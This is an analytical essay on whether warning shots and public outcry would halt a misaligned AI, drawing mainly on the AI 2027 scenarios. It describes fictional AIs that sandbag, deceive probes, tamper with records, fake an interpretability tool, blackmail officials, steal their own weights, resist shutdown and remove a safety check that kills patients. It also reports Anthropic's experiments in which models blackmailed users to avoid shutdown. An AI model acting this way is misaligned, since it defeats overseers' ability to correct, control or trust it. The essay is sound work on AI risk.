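# Whether warning shots and public backlash would halt a misaligned AI before takeover

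## The objection and what has to happen for it to hold

In an AI takeover, an AI system gains power that humans can no longer take back. Most accounts of how this could happen start with a misaligned AI, a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In many of them, there is also a period when people could notice that something is wrong, for example because the system lies to its operators or breaks into a computer it isn't authorized to use. Writers on AI risk call an alarming event like this a warning shot. Some expect that governments and companies would respond by shutting the system down, while others expect only a few weeks of news coverage.

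AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, brought the disagreement to a wide audience. Its two endings split when a committee decides whether to keep using an AI that its own developers suspect is misaligned. The committee restricts the system in the slowdown ending but keeps using it in the race ending, even though a newspaper has printed a leaked memo and the public is angry.

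Many readers find the race ending hard to believe. They argue that people who can see a disaster coming usually act, though often late and clumsily, and that a forecast that leaves this out will wrongly show everyone failing to respond. On this view, voters, generals and the company's own staff all want to live, so once an AI has frightened them, somebody with the power to switch it off will do so.

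### Who holds the objection and who rejects it

Stefan Schubert (2016) made a general version of this objection in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He argued that forecasters have a "sleepwalk bias", meaning that they tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, predictions of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and the Y2K computer bug. He gives two causes. The first is that extending a trend takes less effort than working out how people will interfere with it. The second is that writers don't clearly separate predictions (what they would bet on) from warnings (what will happen unless somebody acts), and a warning that works later looks like a failed prediction.

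Schubert calls the bias a reason to worry less, though one that other considerations can outweigh. Commenters offered the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples, and one noted that only a representative sample of past predictions could settle the matter, which would be hard to collect. Schubert then listed circumstances in which people do sleepwalk into disaster. The disaster may arrive too fast, or the people who matter may not be able to observe it well (he suggests artificial general intelligence as a possible case). It may lack salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. Conflict or free-riding may hinder cooperation, or the problem may be technically harder than anyone thought. AI takeover scenarios tend to combine most of these circumstances, so the bias is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

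Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, applied the argument to AI. He criticized the "assumption of an inattentive humanity" in stories about AI risk, and pointed to responses that came while AI was still fairly harmless: President Biden's executive order on AI, the British safety summit, hearings in Congress, and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists. He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Some of his evidence is now weaker, because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Barnett was also forecasting regulation rather than the shutdown of a system.

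Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, made a related complaint that the case for doom is almost more sociology than computer science, and that sociology is not predictable. Rob Bensinger (2023) quotes him in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* and replies that he does not assume people will fail to panic and ban things. He thinks panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or twenty at the very best, but he would still expect catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035, because nobody would have solved the technical problem. This reply mostly sidesteps the objection, since a twenty-year ban would stop the system that people were afraid of, even if a later one caused a catastrophe.

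Others reject the objection. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, points to COVID-19, after which governments did far less than preparing for a worse pandemic would require. The comparison is fair for preparation against future threats, but a government can order an AI's owner to turn it off, which it can't do with a virus. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, went through the AI 2027 scenario month by month in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). He expects plenty of alarms, each ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them, and he considers only the race ending realistic, not the scenario's other ending.

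Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin comes close to making the sleepwalking complaint about AI 2027. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he faults the scenario for letting the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly where they were. He argues that defenders would have better technology by then, and doesn't appeal to public anger.

### What counts as a halt

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows people an AI system is dangerous while they can still act. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them can decide the argument in advance. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried. This makes it true by definition that warning shots cause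 alarm, because an incident that worries no one doesn't count as one. *Preparing for a warning shot* instead defines one as a public display of misalignment by an AI that falls short of an existential disaster, which leaves open whether anyone reacts. Political scientists use a broader term, focusing event, for any sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem.

Backlash is public hostility strong enough to show up in polls, protests, elections or the legislature. It can stop an AI only if it leads to a binding decision, meaning one made by a person or body with the power to enforce it. Examples are a law, an order, the withdrawal of a licence or a company's decision to shut down its own AI.

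A halt is a binding stop to the training and use of the dangerous system, including use inside the company that built it (internal deployment). News reports often describe weaker measures in similar words.

| Measure | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training and use of the dangerous system, inside the company and outside it | Nothing that involves that system |
| Delay | Training or use, for a while | The same system, later |
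| Restriction on public release | Sales and public access | Internal deployment, including work on the next AI |
| Rule for later models | Whatever the rule forbids in future systems | The system that caused the alarm |

The weaker measures can still help. A delay may give engineers time to find out what is wrong, and a rule may prevent the next case. But a misaligned AI that does a company's research can influence its successors even if no customer ever uses it, so taking it off the market doesn't stop the most worrying use.

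### Five conditions

For a warning shot to end in a halt before takeover, five things have to happen.

1. A visible event occurs.
2. People attribute it to the AI's goals.
3. Alarm spreads beyond specialists.
4. Alarm produces a binding decision.
5. The decision comes in time, and covers internal deployment and rival developers.

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that no visible event would come before the catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption is weaker now because AI abilities have developed unevenly, although an AI with a reason to hide its goals might still behave well until it no longer had to.

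The need for people to blame the AI itself is easier to overlook. If they blame a software bug, a hacker or a careless user, they will fix the bug, pursue the hacker or retrain the user, and leave the AI running. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted people. The essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, concluded from this that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One observer sees a warning where another sees a minor fault with an easy patch, and because nothing terrible happened, the event alone cannot prove either of them right. Harms expects a similar response inside the companies, where managers will see an AI that is wildly misaligned on some days and very cooperative on others, compare it to a difficult employee, and try to manage it better.

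Writers disagree about how widely alarm would spread. In a 2022 story, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a malicious actor using an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the news fading as quickly as that of an oil spill. Schubert replied, in a comment that Barnett reprints, that people understand oil spills and do not take one as a sign of ever more to come. He thought harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more. This seems right for a thousand deaths, but less clearly right for incidents in which AI agents lie to their operators or try to escape their data centres and hurt nobody, which Harms expects only alignment researchers to care about.

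Alarm can also lead governments to make the wrong decision. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) expects intense pressure on governments to step in once AI masters hacking. He thinks this would be bad for people who want a pause, because officials would fear falling behind China's automated hackers. Barnett worries about hasty, poorly targeted laws. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed Congress with strong bipartisan support and made it a crime to bypass copy protection even when nobody infringed a copyright.

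A halt also has to cover enough developers. Harms argues that if one of two competing countries stops and rolls back its models, the other will overtake it, and that if both stop, enthusiasts will take the models to a third country and start again there. He concludes that only a global moratorium is likely to work and that one would be extremely hard to get. The objection doesn't need a fully global moratorium, since a halt in the two or three places able to train such systems might hold for years. But a halt at a single company would leave its rivals free to build another dangerous system.

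### The arithmetic of several hurdles

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each condition has a probability of 0.7 given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold for one event is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

A person can think each step is more likely than not and still put the odds at about five to one against all of them happening. Bensinger has this in mind when he says that adequate strategies are conjunctive, meaning that many things must all go right. He doesn't need special insight into society to doubt that they will.

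But there may be more than one warning shot. If four events occur and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a timely halt is

1 − (1 − 0.168)⁴ ≈ 0.52.

Repeated warning shots help less if the same obstacle recurs. Leaders who refuse to stop after the first event because they fear a foreign rival will probably have the same fear after the second and the fourth. If whatever blocks one attempt blocks every attempt, four events are no better than one, and the chance stays near 0.17. If just one of the five conditions is either met every time or never met, and the other four are independent across events, the chance is about 0.47, and no number of further warning shots can raise it above 0.7.

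None of these figures is an estimate. Raising each condition to 0.9 gives 0.59 for a single event, and lowering each to 0.5 gives 0.03, so the result depends heavily on the inputs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why nobody can supply good ones. An insurer works out the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no such set of past cases exists for existential risk from AI. Meeting one condition may also make another more likely, since an event shocking enough to alarm the whole public probably raises the chance of a binding decision too. Repeated incidents could raise or lower the odds, because by the fourth the public might finally have had enough, or officials might have stopped listening.

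### The timing condition

The response lag is the time between the alarming event and the binding decision taking effect. The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer stop the AI, even if they all want to. A halt works only if

time of the alarming event + response lag < point of no return.

Suppose an AI tries to copy itself out of its data centre on 1 March, and an order to shut it down takes effect nine months later, on 1 December. The order succeeds if the point of no return falls in the following January, but fails if it falls in October, regardless of how angry the public was or how well the order was drafted.

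A fast project brings the point of no return closer. AI 2027 measures speed with a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary research progress that a company makes in one month with the help of its AI. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes seven and a half years of ordinary progress during a nine-month lag. Legislatures and courts have no obvious equivalent, although one could extend Buterin's complaint and say that governments with advanced AI might also decide faster. Harms notes that, as far as he knows, nobody associated with AI 2027 expects events to move as fast as they do in the story, because wars, tariffs, scandals and firm regulation can all slow things down. He puts the median version of the story around 2030 or 2031.

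Secrecy delays public reaction, because outsiders cannot react to a system they do not know about. The longer a company uses its best model only internally, the less time is left for a response. Harms doubts that companies can keep such secrets for long, since they need to show off models to attract investors and staff, and employees like to talk. But he can imagine a company having a model internally in January and comparable ones reaching the market in May, so the public would see nothing for four months.

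Barnett goes further and thinks the secret-project story is out of date. He recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, once pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" that would go from obscurity to dominance within weeks or hours. Barnett instead expects AI abilities to grow visibly over years, with time to study the risks. Those years could shorten the response lag if legislators used them to prepare powers they could invoke at once. But they would not by themselves lengthen the time between a particular system's first alarming act and the point when it can no longer be stopped.

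When that moment comes is disputed. In the scenario, humans lose control because the AI has become superintelligent. In Harms's version, they lose it because they cannot coordinate, which is strictly a failure to decide and not yet a point of no return. But he also expects AIs well short of superintelligence to escape their data centres and set up dead-man's switches that go off if their owners try to shut the AIs down. He thinks several countries would gladly host such an AI in exchange for its help. If working copies are already running abroad, an American order to switch the AI off comes too late, however quickly the president signs it.

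## How AI 2027 portrays a public outcry that does not stop the AI

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds a series of AI agents, each of which speeds up research on the next. Its main rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company. Hostility towards OpenBrain grows for about a year before the public hears that one of its agents may be misaligned. The news causes such an outcry that government officials join the company's executives in controlling its AI. Even so, only ten people vote on whether to keep using the AI.

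### A year of growing hostility

Public hostility to AI begins with jobs. By late 2026 AI agents can do everything a computer science degree teaches, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. But the stock market has risen 30 percent that year, and the Defense Department is quietly expanding its contracts with OpenBrain.

In AI 2027, few people know about OpenBrain's best systems. In January 2027 the company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, install copies of itself on other servers and evade detection. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 only internally and tells only some of its staff and a few dozen officials what it can do, although Chinese spies also find out. The company had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it interprets this to mean external deployment only, so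 the institute gets no access. In May some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs after new security checks, because of fears that they might blow the whistle.

In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of an agent it has used internally since March. Outside evaluators retrain it on data about biological weapons and find that it can then guide amateurs through building a bioweapon. OpenBrain sells access anyway because the model runs on the company's own servers, where users can't retrain it or easily get around its safeguards. By then 25 percent of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove. OpenBrain's American competitors call for immediate regulation to slow it down, but the President already backs the company.

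In August, net approval is falling towards −40 percent. The White House knows AI is deeply unpopular but believes the country will lose catastrophically to China if it stops. It placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on winning the race. These measures respond to people's anger at the time, which is about losing work, and people can't demand the shutdown of an agent they have never heard of.

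In AI 2027, a small group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anyone detects suspicious activity, so the plot doesn't depend on the government having no way to shut them down.

### The leak and what it achieves

Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training has rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and its goals now conflict with OpenBrain's. It plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

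In AI 2027, two kinds of evidence suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which would make sense if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. Probes that read its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Neither finding is proof, because the probes sometimes raise false alarms and AI systems often behave oddly for harmless reasons. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 during an investigation. Management is interested but worries that a pause would let DeepCent, which is two months behind, take the lead.

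In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain's executives and its alignment researchers. Many legislators, mostly in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. Twenty percent of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

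The 20 percent figure measures how prominent the issue is in the public's mind, and by that measure the outcry is very large. According to a footnote, AI has reached the top of Gallup's list of the country's biggest problems for the first time. But the public has no single demand. Some legislators want to stop AI because of job losses, others because of misalignment or dangerous abilities. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have also helped stir up the anger, while the technology industry and the intelligence agencies keep repeating that America must be first.

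The outcry mainly changes who makes decisions. The White House, which was already nervous, amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control but that the government has now established oversight. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive, but give up after intense protests by OpenBrain's employees, the only protests in these months that make the government back down.

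### Why ten people decide

Months earlier, OpenBrain had concluded that the executive branch was basically the only body able to stop it. Congress can question witnesses within weeks, but it never votes on a shutdown in the story. Public anger therefore matters only if it changes minds on the Oversight Committee.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an agent that may be misaligned, and that trusting it further carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead over China. They think the only ways to slow down and stay ahead are to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or to negotiate a last-minute treaty, and they find both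 extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and better monitoring while work continued at almost full speed.

The argument for continuing rests partly on an assumption about who bears the burden of proof. OpenBrain has held since the spring that people who doubt its safety methods must justify their doubts, and a memo built on circumstantial evidence can't meet that standard. If the company instead had to show that Agent-4 was safe, the same evidence would be a strong reason to stop.

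The other assumption is that China would not stop too. In AI 2027, the United States turns down Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty in August, and China is among the countries demanding a pause in October. China may be bluffing, since it would clearly benefit from slowing a competitor that is ahead. But the Americans never find out whether a deal is possible. Having a rival two months behind gives them some reason to continue, but they are still in a race partly because of their own diplomacy.

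### Two votes of six to four

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders too easily convince themselves that they have dealt with the danger. They change the model's written rules of behaviour and lightly retrain it with a new technique, and the warning signs disappear. The underlying problem remains, and Agent-4 now behaves more cautiously to avoid proving the worried researchers right.

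In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, because of "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. The same leak, subpoenas and polls precede both votes, and two members changing sides would reverse the result. AI 2027 describes no event that would explain the change. In this portrayal, backlash can tip a close decision but may also fail to.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates Agent-4 before shutting it down. It first locks the memory that the copies share, so they have to write to each other in English, which humans and weaker AIs can read. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, making the alignment team about five times as large. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about its earlier research, and the copies tell contradictory lies because they can't coordinate their answers. The team learns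 that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings, and had hidden this so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

In the slowdown ending, a restriction comes before the halt and produces the proof that the committee lacked. The quick fixes in the race ending instead remove signs that might have persuaded a doubtful member later. This difference between the endings seems the most useful one for judging real responses. A measure short of a halt can lead to one if it helps people find out what the AI is doing, but it can also make the AI look safe.

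The halt applies only to Agent-4, and the AI race continues. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train its replacement, Safer-1, which is also misaligned but thinks in readable English, so people can catch it plotting. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent continues with an AI that turns out to be misaligned.

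In March 2028 OpenBrain's net approval is around −20 percent, better than before the leak, and most people still want AI development to stop. Every presidential candidate promises some mixture of safety and victory over China. OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April, and in May the government announces it and the company releases a smaller version instructed to improve public feeling about AI. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending, so halting Agent-4 delays it by about four months. The delay matters enormously in the story because OpenBrain uses it to build an AI that follows human orders, but it falls far short of the halt most people wanted.

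### How Agent-5 deals with its opponents

In the race ending, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November after some debate about whether the company can control it. Agent-4 has designed Agent-5 to gather power and remove threats to Agent-4. Older agents still monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up, Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system.

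Agent-5 has read the company's messages and email and is better at office politics than any group of humans. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop it, and ensures that none appears. It also supplies favourable evidence, including a fake tool for reading AI thoughts that passes every test but wrongly declares Agent-5's own thoughts harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. In AI 2027, persuading this committee isn't very hard, since the members already believe that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since the vote, and China is close behind.

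The public has one more chance to influence events that month, when China's leader, frightened by his own safety experts, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans support negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them. This refusal is harder to blame on China than the committee's vote was, because China is now asking to stop.

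In December, senior officials and members of Congress gain access to Agent-5 and talk to it for hours a day. It gives them excellent advice, trades favours, and might blackmail a stubborn official if it is sure nobody will find out. People who refuse to use it lose out to competitors who do. Critics who warn that it is gathering power have only circumstantial evidence, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes that never came true. By 2028 even some safety researchers admit they were wrong, and others mellow after long conversations with Agent-5. People who lose their jobs are happy to let AI replace them because the economy is growing so fast and the government supports them so generously.

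The race ending gives no later approval rating for OpenBrain, but it strongly suggests that hostility has faded. Backlash therefore fails in two ways in the scenario. In October it is strong, but the vote goes against it. It then weakens because Agent-5 makes people richer and gives them no new reason to be afraid. The first failure requires only officials who fear a foreign rival and have incomplete evidence, but the second depends on an AI with political skills far beyond any human's, which nobody has observed.

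### How much time the leak leaves

In its race ending, AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 could perhaps launch an open coup by then, but it waits because humans could probably still shut it down.

The memo leaks on an unspecified day in October. Counting to 31 December, that leaves

- 91 days if the leak comes on 1 October;
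- 61 days if it comes on 31 October.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 gives OpenBrain about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so the company makes roughly nine to thirteen years' worth in as many weeks, even without the further speed-up from Agent-5. The committee has even less time to make a well-informed decision, because Agent-5 controls much of what the committee sees from November onward. Voters have no chance to act in time, because the presidential primaries are not until March 2028.

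The slowdown ending suggests that the public does not react too late. In that ending, the leak, the creation of the committee, the vote, the investigation and the shutdown all happen within a month at most, quickly enough for OpenBrain to have spent October training a less capable model. If the committee in the race ending had voted to stop, it would have had more than enough time.

| Condition for a timely halt | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
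|---|---|---|
| A visible event occurs | Met by the leaked memo | Met by the leaked memo |
| People attribute it to the AI's goals | Partly met; the committee considers the evidence inconclusive | Partly met at the vote, fully met after the investigation |
| Alarm spreads beyond specialists | Met | Met |
| Alarm produces a binding decision to halt | Fails, 6–4 | Met, after a restriction |
| The decision comes in time and covers internal use and rivals | Not reached | In time, covers internal use and American rivals, but not DeepCent |

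The fourth condition fails in the race ending, in large part because the second is weak. The public believes the newspaper's account of a secret AI out of control, while the people with the power to act see a few odd test results that might mean nothing. More public anger wouldn't directly give them better evidence, though it could make them more willing to stop without proof.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

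AI 2027 shows that a leak, a public outcry and continued use of the AI can occur together without anyone wanting to die or behaving absurdly. Anyone who calls that combination impossible has to identify a step that couldn't happen, but a reader can accept the plot as coherent and still think it unlikely. The committee vote in the story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote.

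AI 2027 drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments, companies and AIs. These exercises can reveal moves that a writer working alone would miss. They are weaker as tests of backlash, because someone playing the President faces no angry voters and has no family at risk.

*AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. Its single most likely year for superhuman AI was 2027, but the median estimates were later. It also says that AI could plausibly go from doing most of an engineer's job to beating humans at everything up to five times more slowly, or five times faster, than in the story.

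Those limits affect how much time the public and the government would have to respond. If the period after the leak were five times as long, the 61 to 91 days would become about ten to fifteen months, enough time for Congress to pass a law and perhaps for an election. If it were a fifth as long, it would last 12 to 18 days, and the White House might still be setting up its committee when humans lost control of the AI.

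The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point, and wrote the slowdown ending. This suggests they thought the race ending more likely, though they attach no probability to either vote. They recommend neither ending and reject many of the choices in both, but they consider slowing down a better decision than racing. Their actual proposal came later, in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

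### Objections to its politics

Some readers find the public response much too mild for what happens to the job market. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, yet politics goes on with polls, hearings and job programmes. One critic argued online that replacing most white-collar work would end the world as people know it, and that the authors hadn't thought this through. Another reader replied that there isn't enough time for widespread disorder, because only four months pass between the release of Agent-3-mini and the crucial decisions in the race ending.

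AI 2027 explains the public's mild reaction in a footnote. In the scenario, AI has also created some new jobs, unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, and economists disagree about the effects. This makes the reaction more believable, but only if the economy would really absorb such a shock so smoothly. Mass layoffs before the leak could leave the committee facing a far angrier public, although that anger might lead to more unemployment insurance and no shutdown.

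In a 2025 interview, US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. His answer gives some indication of how a real official might reason. He didn't rule out a pause, but even without the pressure of an emergency, he raised the same concern that prevails in the vote in the scenario's race ending.

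Other readers think the politics is too hopeful. Harms, for example, finds only the race ending realistic. Another reader asked why Agent-4, which handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, would let a committee shut it down. It could plant a hidden way to escape, let a competitor steal it, or leak damaging information about members who favoured caution. Kokotajlo called this the best objection he had received so far. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, that the committee might lock its memory before it could react, and that an escape attempt would be risky. He added that no players in the team's wargames had tried these strategies, perhaps for lack of imagination. He also said that the race ending already describes an AI using politics to get its way, so the objection mainly makes the slowdown ending less likely.

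### A second scenario, with deaths and a new law

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the government responds more competently and Agent-4 resists. Two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are now only a month behind OpenBrain, and the pressure to earn money leads companies to bring powerful agents to market earlier.

In this version, the first alarm comes when four intensive care patients die of medication overdoses. A hospital network had asked NeuroMorph's agent, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication, and the agent removed a rarely used safety check to make the program faster. NeuroMorph's researchers read the agent's logs and find that it knew about the danger but went ahead without telling the engineers. Protests break out in several states, where people are already angry about unemployment and suicides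 connected with AI.

NeuroMorph immediately takes Neuro-2 off the market. The White House assigns more officials to oversee the AI companies, and Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for national security tests. Congress also provides $1.5 billion for research into understanding and controlling AI. All this happens in May and June 2027.

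The response is quick and substantial, but it doesn't halt development. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent, trains a successor and deploys it internally by the end of August, although it can't rule out that the misalignment has only become harder to see. In the earlier table's terms, the deaths lead to a restriction on public release and a rule for later models. The author argues in his commentary that the deaths and job losses also prepare the public and the government to respond more aggressively to the later memo about Agent-4.

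The memo leaks on 10 October. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory under public pressure, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's agent, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its records, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides that it can't let an AI run if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". By the end of the month, the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4.

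The evidence is about as inconclusive as it was for the Oversight Committee, but the President requires less proof. He can also keep Elara-3 running under strict controls, whereas OpenBrain's committee could only go back to an older agent. According to the AI Futures Project scenario, countries with another capable AI have less to lose by giving up Agent-4. So although close competition makes each company more reluctant to slow down, it may also make it easier for a government to stop one of them.

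This halt does not stop Agent-4. Early in October, before the leak, it helped Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepCent later freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to computers around the world. On 5 November it has its weights posted on public websites, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. Agent-4 and a Chinese AI estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and they settle for a secret deal that leaves humans with control of Earth but only a quarter of the resources in space.

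Kokotajlo finds this sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen often in the group's tabletop exercises. He also admits that the original slowdown ending was flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans switch it off. If he is right, a halt has to come before the AI's weights are copied outside the company. In this story that happens before the public knows anything is wrong, so even an order given on the day of the leak would have come too late to stop every copy.

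## Arguments about whether a misaligned AI would give a usable warning

In *AI 2027*, the evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is inconclusive. A real misaligned AI might give people much better evidence, or none. Pessimists doubt that a warning would help, for several separate reasons. The AI might hide its goals, and people might misread its behaviour or get used to it. People might also have no plan ready, or their fear might make them build AI faster.

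### Why a capable AI might behave well

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. The argument has four premises.

1. The AI has lasting goals that conflict with its developers' goals.
2. It understands that the developers will retrain it or shut it down if they find out.
3. It can predict which of its actions they would detect.
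4. It expects to be able to win later.

If all four hold, the AI does best by behaving well until it can win, and people see nothing alarming before then. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, places the change in behavior at the point where the AI becomes capable enough to resist its operators and no longer needs to pretend. Until then, the AI gains by seeming friendly because the operators can still shut it down.

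The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources could acquire human values much more easily than it could fake them, because lies soon become hard to maintain. A related prediction, the "sordid stumble", is that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it has learned to lie well.

But an AI can learn to mislead people without first telling a clumsy lie. Suppose a company rewards a newsfeed AI whenever readers label a story unbiased. The AI might discover that one blatantly slanted story makes the twenty around it look fair, and then find similar tricks for other kinds of readers. It would become steadily more manipulative by doing what its training rewards. Developers could still catch this by testing the AI on simulated readers, but only if they thought to check for manipulation.

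A better reply disputes the fourth premise, because companies replace their models often and a weak AI with unwanted goals may never get a later chance. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* therefore expects AIs at or below human level to try deceitful and destructive plans that will probably fail, and gives the example of a botched plan that kills 100,000 people. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise suggests that a model might make a clumsy or partial attempt if it expects retraining to change its values before it is capable of takeover.

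A little arithmetic shows when this reply works. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, *s* the chance that its goals survive until a stronger AI can act on them, and *w* the chance that the stronger AI would win. An AI that cares only about winning will act now if

*p* > *s* × *w*.

If *s* is 0.02 and *w* is 0.9, the AI should act now if its chance of success exceeds 1.8 percent. If *s* is 0.8 and *w* is unchanged, it should wait until its chance exceeds 72 percent. An AI's goals can survive even if the AI doesn't. A company that trains each model in much the same way as the last, or with the last one's help, may pass on the same goals. Agent-4 can be patient because it designs its own successor. Frequent replacement is therefore most likely to produce warnings when successive models have different goals.

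### How long AIs might be alarming but beatable

The reply to the concealment argument holds only if there is a period when AIs misbehave visibly but can't yet take over. The length of that period depends largely on the order in which AIs become able to take over, deceive people, and judge whether a takeover would succeed. If deception and judgment come first, the first serious attempt will probably work. If judgment comes last, overconfident AIs will try too early and fail.

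Nobody knows whether an AI would start seeking power before it learned to hide its misbehaviour. Recognising that power is useful may take much the same understanding as avoiding getting caught. If so, the period of open misbehaviour could be brief even if AI in general improved slowly.

Visible misbehavior may also stop long before AIs are able to take over. Suppose AIs start to misbehave visibly in January, learn to hide it by July, and become able to take over three years after that. People would have three and a half years to act, but only six months of incidents to persuade them. Worse, they might mistake the drop in incidents for progress. If a developer penalizes an AI for lying, the AI may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect, and the number of detected lies will fall.

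A sudden jump in ability would shorten or eliminate the warning period. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* concedes that AI could go very quickly from 25 percent of human capability to 300 percent. People can lengthen the period by getting better at detection, perhaps with help from weaker AIs they trust more. One proposal is to let an AI that tries to escape believe it has succeeded, feed it false responses, and watch what it does next. An attempt to make a biological weapon would then be far more persuasive evidence than a blocked attempt to copy some files.

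So far, visible misbehaviour has come before the ability to take over. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AIs from across the industry sometimes blackmailed a user in experiments to avoid being shut down. In the summer of 2026 it described four more failures, all in simulations. AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Anthropic stresses that these were not real incidents but calls them "early warning signs".

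This is good evidence against the claim that nothing alarming will happen before a takeover, but much weaker evidence that AIs are not also hiding things, because a successful deception would not appear in such a report.

### A bug, a bad test or a bad user

Even if an AI misbehaves openly, people may not conclude that its goals are the problem. They can blame a bug, an unrealistic test or a user who provoked it, and the company that owns the AI has an interest in blaming whichever cause is cheapest to fix.

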